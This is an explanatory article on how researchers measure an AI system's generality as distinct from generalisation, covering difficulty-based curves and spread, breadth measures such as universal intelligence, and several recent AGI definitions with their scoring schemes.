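# Generality as a measure of capability, and how it relates to generalisation

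## Tasks, difficulty, training data and test data

Researchers ascribe generality and generalisation to people, animals and computer programs, usually when they want to know what something can do beyond a single job. Generality concerns how a system's successes are distributed over tasks, including whether they cover a wide range and, above all, whether they cover every task up to some level of difficulty. Generalisation concerns whether what a system learned from some cases still holds for cases that played no part in the learning. "System" here means whatever attempts the tasks, such as a chess program, a language model, a rat or a schoolchild.

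People confuse generality with generalisation because the words share a root and both are applied to systems that can do more than one narrow thing, but judging them requires different evidence. To judge generality, one needs a record of a system's successes and failures across many tasks, such as translation, chess and arithmetic. It does not matter how the system acquired its skills, so one can ask how general a pocket calculator is even though it never learned anything. To judge generalisation, one has to know what the system learned from, because the question is whether it can handle new cases, such as recognising cats in photographs it has not seen before. The task can be as narrow as telling one species of iris from another.

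### Tasks, items and averages

A task is a kind of job, such as adding numbers or naming the object in a photograph. An item, called an "instance" in many papers, is one concrete case of a task, such as 34 + 58 or one particular photograph. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that different research groups use to compare their systems. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe the usual procedure. The testers score the system on every item, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though a score can also reflect speed, the quality of the output or the total reward in a game. They then summarise the scores in a few figures. The most common is the average score. When every item is scored 0 or 1, the average is the success rate, the share of items that the system got right.

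Suppose that two invented systems take a five-item test in arithmetic.

| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | right | wrong |
| 34 + 58 | right | wrong |
| 346 × 7 | right | right |
| 318 × 46 | wrong | right |
| 7,382 × 4,916 | wrong | right |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |

A and B look equal if you see only the bottom row, but they fail on different items. A fails when the numbers get long, as a schoolchild might. B multiplies four-digit numbers correctly but gets 7 + 5 wrong, which could happen in a program with a good routine for multiplication and a broken one for addition. The average also depends on which items the testers chose. If they add five more sums like 7 + 5, and each system performs as before, A's score rises to 80% and B's drops to 30%, although neither system has changed.

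Burnell and colleagues give a real example, a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time, but men with lighter skin only 0.8% of the time. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the accuracy would have been much higher with no improvement in the program. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes the extreme case, a system that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in another. If the second group makes up 5% of the test, the system still scores 95%.

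Averaging over tasks also requires choosing how much each task should count. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has more than 200 tasks, and in a plain average a task about understanding sports weighs as much as one about causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues remark that researchers seldom explain such choices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks and models on a common scale, acknowledges a related weakness in its method. The method takes each benchmark's average as input, so splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

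That work used averages because many benchmarks have no public item-by-item results. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely publish item-by-item results, and comes with a collection of 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The study of generality needs such data because generality depends on which items a system got right, and an average doesn't show that.

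### What a difficulty scale adds

The obvious difference between A and B is that A fails the hard items and B fails the easy ones. Saying this requires a difficulty scale, a rule that gives each item a number for how hard it is. For the arithmetic test, one could count the pairs of digits a person must combine on paper, ignoring carries. That gives 1 for 7 + 5, then 2, 3 and 6 for the next items, and 16 for the last. This measure of difficulty is intrinsic because it comes from the item itself. One could also give the test to a few hundred pupils and use the share who get each item wrong, which would be an extrinsic measure because it depends on how others performed. The two measures will often roughly agree, but they can differ. For example, 100 × 100 involves nine pairs of digits, more than the six in 318 × 46, yet hardly any pupil would get it wrong.

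A difficulty scale lets testers plot a system's success rate on the vertical axis against difficulty on the horizontal axis, with easy items on the left and hard ones on the right. Testers prefer many items at each level, because with only one the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. Given a hundred sums per level, A might get 99 right at level 1, 95 at level 3, 40 at level 6 and none at level 16. Its line would start near the top and fall, while B's would start near the bottom and rise. A system that guesses, with the same chance of being right at every level, would produce a flat line. The plot for a single system is called an agent characteristic curve, and one account of generality is based entirely on its shape.

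In the example, B failed both additions and passed all three multiplications. We can equally well say that B fails on easy items or that it can multiply but not add. We can't tell from these five items which description is better, because every addition is easier than every multiplication. A tester would also need to include some long additions and some very short multiplications. Sorting the same results by difficulty or by kind of task can lead to different conclusions about how general a system is.

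### The g factor

Psychologists have had their own meaning of "general" for more than a century. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts this pattern among the best-replicated findings in psychology, though its explanation is still disputed. The g factor (g for "general") is a statistic that summarises how strongly scores on different mental tests rise and fall together across a group of people. A person can be high or low on g relative to the group, but that doesn't measure how general the person is. If a school added twenty points to every pupil's mathematics mark, the balance between each pupil's subjects would shift and some pupils would look far more lopsided, but the correlations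 between subjects, and therefore g, would stay the same. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on about a hundred days each, and compared the pattern of scores between people with the pattern within each person over time. The g factor was much less prominent within persons, and the patterns differed from one person to the next. These data show how a person's scores fluctuate together from day to day, rather than how evenly that person's abilities are spread, but they are a good reason not to treat a group statistic as a description of any one member.

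### Training data and held-out data

Unlike the concepts above, generalisation can't be assessed without knowing how a system acquired its abilities. A machine-learning system acquires them from examples, which are called its training data. Suppose that a program learns arithmetic from 1,000 worked sums. It would be a mistake to test it on the same 1,000 sums, because a program that had only memorised the answers would score 100% and still be unable to solve a new sum. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge handout for students, adds that if the builders knew the training data already contained every possible case, they might as well use a lookup table instead of machine learning.

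The remedy is to set some cases aside before training and use them only for testing. These are called held-out data, or test data. For instance, the program might learn from 1,000 of 1,200 sums and be tested on the other 200. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses the word "generalization" only for the challenge of finding model settings that predict accurately on unseen data, which is what the split is meant to measure. The textbook adds that practitioners seldom struggle to do well on the training data.

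The usual procedure assumes that training data and held-out data come from the same source. In the workbook example, the builders shuffle all 1,200 sums and split them into two piles, so any difference in difficulty or oddness between the piles is due to luck. Statisticians say that both piles are samples from the same distribution, a fixed pattern of which cases turn up and how often. If the assumption holds and the held-out pile is large enough, the success rate on it is a good estimate of the success rate on all further cases from that source. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, more cautiously expresses the hope that the test set will serve as a fresh sample.

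*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of programs that sort small photographs into ten classes, supports this caution. It points out that researchers usually have no precise definition of the distribution their data came from, which makes it hard to say whether a new set of cases comes from the same one. Next year's edition of the workbook might count as the same source, or it might not if a new author uses longer numbers. The source also limits what the test can show. If the workbook contains only additions of two-digit numbers, the 200 held-out sums do too, and a perfect score on them doesn't show whether the program can multiply.

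Held-out data also become a less reliable test the more often they are used. The Cambridge handout gives a thought experiment in which two methods each classify 40% of all cases reliably and do no better than a coin flip on the other 60%, so both have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test set of 100 items, the established method happens to score 68% and a researcher's new one 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, tries again, and after eight experiments reaches 77%. The method has not improved, because each change only repeated the coin flips, and eight independent rounds of sixty flips will produce at least one score that high roughly three times in ten. Careful researchers therefore split their data into three parts. They train on one, tune their system on a separate development set (also called a validation set), and keep the test set for the end, ideally for a single use.

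For recent large language models, the split between training and test data is itself in doubt. These models learn from enormous collections of internet text, and as Hardt's essay notes, the people who evaluate such a model neither know nor control what it was trained on. A question that the testers regard as new may have been in the training data, perhaps with its answer. This casts doubt on any claim about generalisation. It affects claims about generality less directly, because the system did succeed on the items recorded, but leaked answers can make that record look better than the system's performance on new items of the same kind.

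### The accounts

Researchers have developed these ideas into several accounts. On the difficulty-based account, a system is general to the extent that it succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails only beyond it. On the breadth account, generality depends on the number and variety of the kinds of task a system does well. The standard account in machine learning concerns generalisation, measured by accuracy on held-out data. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which produces programs and game players through repeated variation and selection, have judged the results by their average performance over all possible tests or at each level of test difficulty. On another account, a system is general if it can learn new tasks from little experience.

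These accounts disagree about whether difficulty belongs to the task itself or depends on who attempts it. Whether stronger systems stop failing on easy tasks is more of a factual question, though the answer depends partly on what counts as easy. It is also unclear whether generalising well makes a system general, or whether being general makes it generalise well.

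## Generality as success on all tasks up to a level of difficulty

No real system can succeed on every task, because memory, time and energy run out and some tasks will always be too hard. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a fully general system as one that succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so an assistant that could do a wide range of simple things and nothing else would be highly general but not very capable. Most people find it easier to picture the opposite case, a savant who excels at a few hard things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues think the phrase "general intelligence" has conflated generality with capability.

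They therefore measure capability and generality separately. Capability is roughly how far up the difficulty scale a system reaches, and generality is how close it comes to succeeding on every task below that point. If the difficulty scale comes from the tasks themselves, a tester can compute both numbers for a single individual without comparing it to any others, which is impossible with g.

### Two agents with the same average

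The paper begins with two agents (its term for whatever attempts the tasks) and six tasks of four items each. Both agents get 15 of the 24 items right, an average of 0.625. Agent a gets two or three items right in every task. Agent b gets all four right in three tasks, three in another and none in the other two.

A natural way to compare the agents' generality is to compute the variance of each agent's task scores, the average squared distance from its own mean. Agent a's variance is 0.016 and agent b's is 0.203, so a looks much more general. Agent a has some success on every task, while b has none on two of them.

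The paper gives several reasons to distrust this. A score of 0.75 on one task may not be worth the same as 0.75 on another. The variance also depends on how the items are sorted into tasks. Sorting the same 24 items into four subject domains instead shows that agent a fails every item in one of them. If each domain has six items, a scores 0 out of 6 there and 15 out of 18 elsewhere. The original tasks hid this gap because that domain's items were scattered among them. Computing the variance over single items removes the need for grouping, but it makes the two agents indistinguishable. For results that are simply right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is about 0.234 for both.

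The most serious problem is that variance does not account for difficulty. Agent b is consistently right on easy items and its success drops sharply as the items get harder, while agent a is inconsistent at every level. Agent b is more general by the paper's definition, so variance ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

Test designers usually avoid part of this problem by leaving out very easy and very hard items, which don't help to rank people because everyone passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. The paper argues for putting these items back. A test without easy items can't reveal that a system fails on them.

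### Capability, spread and generality

The calculation starts from a difficulty scale, which the authors call a difficulty function. Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on items of difficulty h. Capability, C for short, is the area under the agent characteristic curve, with ψ(h) plotted against h:

C = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Since ψ(h) is a proportion, C is in the same units as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, C doesn't depend on how many items the testers included at each level, because extra items at one level only make the estimate of ψ at that level more precise.

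An area can be calculated for any set of points, even when the curve is jagged. Reading capability off the point where the curve drops most steeply, and generality off the slope there, works for smooth S-shaped curves, but real ones are often too jagged. For example, the curve for a simple computer program on 25 letter-series puzzles looks like the edge of a saw.

To measure generality, one has to know where on the scale the successes lie. The authors compute

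M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh,

which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty. Dividing M by C gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For an agent that solves everything up to C and nothing beyond, this average is C/2, so M is C²/2. No other curve with the same area has a smaller M, because any success taken out of the solid block from 0 to C has to go somewhere harder. The authors use the distance from this minimum to define the spread:

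S = √(2M − C²)

Spread is zero for a perfect step and increases as successes move towards harder tasks. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, 1/S, so it is infinite for a perfect step. The square root keeps spread in units of difficulty. If the success rate starts close to 100% and falls along the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. An agent with capability 10 and spread 2 would succeed on about 84% of tasks at difficulty 8, 50% at 10, and 16% at 12.

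Three invented agents face tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. Low solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Half solves half the tasks at every difficulty. High solves no tasks up to difficulty 5 and every task above it. All three have an average success rate of 50%. The table adds a fourth agent, Slope, whose success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10.

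| Agent | Average | Capability C | M | Spread S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Slope | 50% | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | +0.82 |
| Half | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| High | 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | −1 |

High's row is easy to check without calculus. High's successes run from difficulty 5 to 10, so their average difficulty is 7.5, and multiplying that by its capability of 5 gives M = 37.5. Then 2M − C² is 75 − 25 = 50, and the square root of 50 is about 7.07.

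### The normalised version

A spread of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the difficulty scale, so the paper also defines a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. For difficulties from 0 to some maximum q, a flat curve has a squared spread of C(q − C). The worst possible curve, with all the successes at the hard end, has twice that. With C = 5 and q = 10, these are 25 and 50, the squared spreads of Half and High. Normalised generality is calculated by subtracting the flat value from the agent's squared spread, dividing by the difference between the worst value and the flat one, taking the square root and reversing the sign.

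For Low, this means taking the root of (0 − 25)/(50 − 25), or −1, which has no real square root. The same happens for every agent that does better than a flat curve. The intended root must be a signed one, which takes the root of the absolute value and then restores the sign, since only this gives the stated range. The paper calls agents with a negative score "abstruse" because they fail more on the easy items than on the hard ones.

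The root in the normalised score magnifies small departures from a flat curve, so an agent whose squared spread is only 1% of the way from flat to perfect already scores 0.1. The score also depends on where the scale ends, so it is safest for comparing agents on the same range of difficulties. Suppose the testers extend the scale from 10 to 20 by adding harder tasks, and all the agents fail every one of them. The raw spreads stay the same, but Half's normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.82 and High's from −1 to about +0.58, even though High still can't do a single task below difficulty 5. As the scale gets longer, the normalised generality of every fixed curve moves towards +1. This is in tension with the paper's advice to use a wide range of difficulties, so that every agent succeeds fully at the bottom and fails completely at the top.

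Different curves can also have the same capability and spread. An agent that fails everything below 2.5, solves everything from 2.5 to 7.5 and fails everything above has a capability of 5 and a spread of 5, the same as Half. A tester who saw only those two numbers could not tell an agent that is equally unreliable at every difficulty from one that is reliable only at middle difficulties.

### Prediction and transitivity

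According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, an agent can become more capable without becoming less general. Suppose an agent's whole curve moves k units to the right, with complete success at every difficulty below k. Its capability rises to C + k, and M rises by kC + k²/2. Both 2M and C² then rise by 2kC + k², so the spread stays the same. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report that contains the proofs, illustrates this with two agents whose capabilities are 10.50 and 14.51 and whose spreads are both 0.25. The definitions therefore don't force a trade-off between capability and generality, and only measurement can show whether real systems have one.

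High generality also makes an agent more predictable. If you know that Low is fully general and has a capability of 5, you can predict its result on any task whose difficulty you know. One part of this predictability is called task transitivity, which means that a fully general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one, so a tester who sees it succeed at difficulty 5 can skip the easier tasks.

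An agent with low generality can still be predictable. High's results are as regular as Low's, and anyone who has seen its curve can predict them perfectly, but the usual inference from success on hard tasks to success on easy ones fails. Half's curve isn't enough to predict its results on individual tasks, because it could come from an agent that guesses on every task or from a specialist that reliably solves a particular half of the tasks at each level. The specialist is predictable once someone finds out which half. In the 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo separated the two by counting a task as solved only if the agent's chance of success passed a threshold, such as 70%. The guesser then gets zero at every level, while the specialist still gets half. The 2021 definition averages the results directly, so both have a spread of 5.

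The corresponding property for pairs of agents is agent transitivity. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. This is not guaranteed if generality is less than perfect, even if one agent's curve lies above the other's at every level. An agent with 60% success at difficulty 4 and another with 50% may solve largely different tasks. Similarly, in the General Video Game AI competition, where programs play games they have not seen before, different programs do best on different games. According to the 2018 report, a group of fully general agents, each working on the whole task, can do no better than its best member, since the others solve nothing that this one can't. Specialists have more to gain from pooling their answers.

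These properties matter when the mix of tasks changes. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which takes up the 2021 curve and its spread, argues that a rule based only on average scores can't predict performance on a new mix of difficulties. For example, if 90% of the tasks in actual use have a difficulty below 5, the invented agent Low will succeed on 90% of all tasks in use, Half on 50% and High on 10%, although all three had the same average in testing. This prediction uses the curve itself, which the single figure for generality only summarises.

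Individual generality can also help explain the g factor. If everyone in a population is fully general and people differ in capability, anyone who passes a hard item also passes the easier ones, so results on any two items that some people pass and others fail will be positively correlated. Hernández-Orallo puts the average correlation between items at about 0.47 when capability and difficulty follow matching bell curves. If the items are grouped at random into tests with the same range of difficulties, the average correlation between tests is above 0.99. But a strong g doesn't show that individuals are general, because a population of agents with flat curves at different heights can also produce positive correlations.

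### The argument from limited resources

One argument for expecting systems to be general is that a system with limited resources can succeed most often by solving easy tasks. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort and a task of difficulty h takes h units. It can solve four tasks of difficulty 1, 2, 3 and 4, or a single task of difficulty 10. If all five tasks occur equally often and carry the same reward, solving the four easier tasks earns four times as much reward.

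The 2018 report makes the same comparison for an agent that already solves every task up to difficulty 10. With 10.5 more units of effort, the agent can learn to solve every task between 10 and 11, which adds 1 to its capability. If it instead uses the same effort to specialise, say in one tenth of the tasks at each level from 10 to 17.6, it adds only about 0.76.

In this argument, M stands for the total effort behind an agent's successes. Low, Half and High all have a capability of 5, but their total efforts are 12.5, 25 and 37.5 units, so High uses three times as much effort as Low. Squared spread is then twice the effort that an agent uses beyond the minimum for its capability. This interpretation is the best reason for choosing this formula over the many others that would also give a perfect step a spread of zero.

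The argument depends heavily on tasks being equally frequent and equally rewarded. If the task that requires 10 units of resources occurs five times as often as each of the others, the specialist outscores the generalist five to four. Hernández-Orallo accepts this, and expects specialisation wherever the same few problems keep recurring. Generality is an advantage when the environment is hard to predict. Some tasks, such as navigating and eating, stay much the same over a species' history, and even a fairly general animal may have specialised adaptations for them.

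The budget example also assumes that each solution requires its own separate resources. The 2018 report applies this assumption to an agent that stores a solution for every task. If difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest program that solves a task, there are about 2^h solutions of length h. Storing all of them up to length 10 means storing 2,047 solutions, which take up 18,434 bits. The next level would need 22,528 bits, more than all the previous levels combined. So an agent with a fixed repertoire can be general with little storage only if the maximum difficulty it covers is low. An agent that learns solutions as it needs them avoids most of the storage but needs data and learning time instead. Solutions may also share parts, such as a method of carrying digits that works for every long addition, and broad coverage then takes fewer resources than the simple sum suggests.

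Hernández-Orallo also simulated the pressure on resources. He generated 200 individuals with random results on 200 items and found practically no correlation between capability and generality (−0.01). When only those with at least 50% capability survived, the correlation was 0.08. When only those whose effort was less than double the minimum survived, it was 0.39, and with both conditions it was 0.62. This is a useful illustration but weak evidence about evolution. Since spread is a measure of excess effort, selecting for low effort comes close to selecting for generality directly. The simulation also doesn't test whether the resource needs of brains or computer programs really follow this pattern.

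### How the measure developed

The curve is much older than the measure of generality. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces it to the "person characteristic curves" that psychologists described in 1975 and 1983. These belong to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together, from one table of results. Most of the models assume that everyone does better on easier items. When someone does better on harder ones, psychologists usually suspect that something went wrong with the test. For example, a weak student may have copied the answers to hard questions from an able neighbour, or an able student who is still learning English may have misread some easy ones. Louis Guttman's scale from the 1940s describes the ideal case, a spread of zero, in which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one.

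Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, studied performance over all possible tasks using what he then called agent response curves. In the C-test, people continue a series of letters, and the difficulty scale is based on the length and running time of the programs that generate each series. He already used the area under the curve as a total score, and showed that an agent better at easy tasks and an agent better at hard tasks can have curves with equal areas. He did not yet have a measure of this difference, and wrote that which agent's strength matters more depends on the evaluator's interests. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, a note that first appeared in 2015, worked out how to draw such curves both for whole tasks and for single instances of one task, but still gave no numerical measure of generality.

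Two such numbers appeared in 2018. The report *I.G.*, dated March, already has the formula for spread. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) used a different formula to study programs that play video games. They point out that people consider an ordinary pocket calculator general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, but would not consider it general if it could multiply only even numbers. They describe a general agent as one that is "consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones". To measure this, they compute the variance of the agent's results at each level of difficulty, add up the variances, and take the reciprocal of the sum.

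This formula gives Low and High the same generality. Low succeeds at every task up to level 5 and fails at every task above it, and High does the reverse. Both therefore have zero variance at every level, which makes their generality infinite. Half has a variance of 0.25 at each level, which adds up to 2.5 over ten levels and gives a generality of 0.4. An agent that solved all the odd-numbered levels and none of the even-numbered ones would also have infinite generality. The formula captures the word "consistently" in the paper's description, but it doesn't measure whether the successes are on the easier tasks.

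The flaw probably mattered less in practice than this suggests. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated the difficulty of each game from the results of the programs they were studying, so the easy games are mostly the ones that many programs beat, and few programs will have a curve like High's. A difficulty scale that comes from the tasks themselves does not make such curves unlikely. The 2021 paper uses the spread formula, which does separate Low from High, and adds the normalised score. It applies both to people, animals and machines.

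### Dependence on the difficulty function

Every number in this account comes from a curve, which can't be drawn until someone has chosen a difficulty function. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that "The choice of the difficulty function now plays a prominent role", and later write that their only other assumption is the range of difficulties. The objection is that the account may only replace one arbitrary choice with another. Instead of deciding how to group the items, as they did when using the variance, testers who use the spread have to decide how hard the items are.

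Even a change of units that keeps the tasks in the same order can alter the results, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in 2018. Suppose each difficulty h on the scale from 0 to 10 is replaced by h²/10. The new scale also runs from 0 to 10 and ranks the tasks in the same order, but the old midpoint of 5 is now at 2.5. All three agents had a capability of 5 on the old scale. On the new one, High has the highest capability, 7.5, even though it fails all the easy tasks. Low's capability falls to 2.5, and Half's stays at 5 if it still solves half the tasks at every level.

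The same change can reverse a comparison of generality. Suppose one agent solves every task of difficulty below 1, half of those between 1 and 3, and none beyond, so its spread is 1. A second agent solves every task below 7, half between 7 and 8, and none beyond. Its spread is 0.5, so it is more general. On the new scale, the first agent solves half the tasks between 0.1 and 0.9, and the second solves half between 4.9 and 6.4. Their spreads become 0.4 and 0.75, so the first agent is now more general. To choose between the scales, we need a reason to think that equal steps on one of them are equal in a meaningful way. The argument from limited resources gives such a reason when difficulty measures the effort a task requires, but then we have to measure effort. One way is to use the length and running time of programs, but the 2018 report notes that these depend on which abstract computer we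 take as the reference, and that another choice could give quite different scores for capability and generality.

An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it has a spread of zero however the difficulty scale is stretched or squeezed, so we only need to agree on how the tasks rank to call it fully general. Without an agreed ranking, even that claim is open to dispute. If the ranking were reversed, for example, the tasks Low fails would be the easy ones, and Low would get High's score of −1.

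## Generality as breadth across many kinds of task

On the breadth account, a system is general if it does well on many different kinds of task. This fits everyday usage. Most people would call a pocket calculator narrow because it only does arithmetic, although it can count as highly general within multiplication on the difficulty-based account. Testers who measure breadth don't have to rank tasks by difficulty, but they must decide which kinds of task to include and how much each one counts.

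### Universal intelligence

The most inclusive answer is to count every task that a computer could set. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay on rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), credits Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter with making the idea of a general AI more precise in 2007. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper, *Universal Intelligence*, turns this into a formula:

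Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game or problem that a computer program could run. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum covers all such environments and weights each by 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

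The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Simple environments can still be hard, however. For example, the rules of Go fit into a short program, but Go is difficult to play well.

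The usual objection is that the simplest environments dominate the sum. Suppose there were exactly one environment of each length, with weights of 1/2 for 1 bit, 1/4 for 2 bits, 1/8 for 3 bits and so on. An agent that earned full reward in the ten simplest environments and nothing anywhere else would score 0.999. An agent that earned nothing in the simplest environment and full reward in all the others would score 0.5. In the real sum many environments can share a length, but the weights still add up to a finite total, so a finite set of environments determines every agent's score to within a small margin. Many of the shortest programs are also dull, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does.

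A defender can reply that any serious candidate will master the dull environments, so the differences between candidates' scores come from the other environments. That is fair, but those differences may then be very small, and the score itself will be a poor measure of breadth.

The score depends on the choice of reference computer, as difficulty scales based on program length do. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, some reference computer gives that agent a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. No general method exists for computing K either, so the formula is more useful as a definition than as a test.

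### Graded scales

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance against people on five levels above "No AI", and separately label its scope as narrow or general. *AGI Defined*, a news summary of the paper, describes the result as a series of milestones between a calculator and superintelligence.

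| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

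A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. In a 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and similar chatbots at the "Emerging AGI" level, and according to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still placed the best systems at that level.

The scale allows for a system that is general but weak, and Todd suggests GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a possible example. But the scope has only two values, and a general system earns a level by reaching it on "most" tasks, which the scale doesn't list. If there were ten kinds of task and "most" meant more than half, a system at the 95th percentile on six of them and useless at the other four would be an Expert AGI. The human percentiles also depend on which tools and how much time people get. As a reader of Todd's essay remarks, a mathematician with algebra software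 can do far more than the same mathematician with a pencil.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two-way split with five steps, which run from systems built for one task, through systems that cover more tasks and domains, to fully general systems. It rates generality separately from autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy, which is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. A program that only plays Go stays on the bottom step however well it plays. Five steps are an improvement on two, but they only give an order. The distance from the first step to the second need not equal the distance from the fourth to the fifth, so an average of these ratings would mean little.

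### The 2025 definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It divides this into ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

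| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are divided among its parts. Visual processing, for example, gives 4 points for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a complex scene. GPT-5 scored 2 for perception, 2 for generation and zero for the rest. A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not learn from new experience after training.

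*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, argues that taking the domains from an existing theory helps because anyone who drops a domain after seeing a favoured system do badly in it must openly revise the definition. The paper also notes that breadth here means coverage of the ten domains and does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

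The theory doesn't determine the weights, though. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they describe this as one of many possible configurations. GPT-5 would score 97% if an evaluator counted only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but about 28% if they counted only the two kinds of long-term memory, visual processing and speed.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but arrives at a very different measure. It keeps five domains, scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives the sensorimotor domain half the total weight because of the body's role in human cognition. A model with full marks in the other four domains and no sensorimotor ability would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, so lacking a body would not lower this model's score on their scale.

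Another list of ten, from Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into cognitive faculties. They propose comparing a system with people on each faculty. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March and launched a public competition to build the tests it needs.

No later scores on the 2025 definition seem to have appeared. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out. The definition specifies tasks and gives examples but includes no automatic test, so people have to grade each system by hand and may disagree.

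In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, forecast a 50% chance of a company releasing a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

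Without scores, public arguments about newer models have little evidence to draw on. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced on September 6, 2026 that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, another co-author of the 2025 definition, objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition.

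### Penalising uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to make the overall score reflect uneven performance across domains. With an arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 in four domains and another scores 0.5 in all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 0 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

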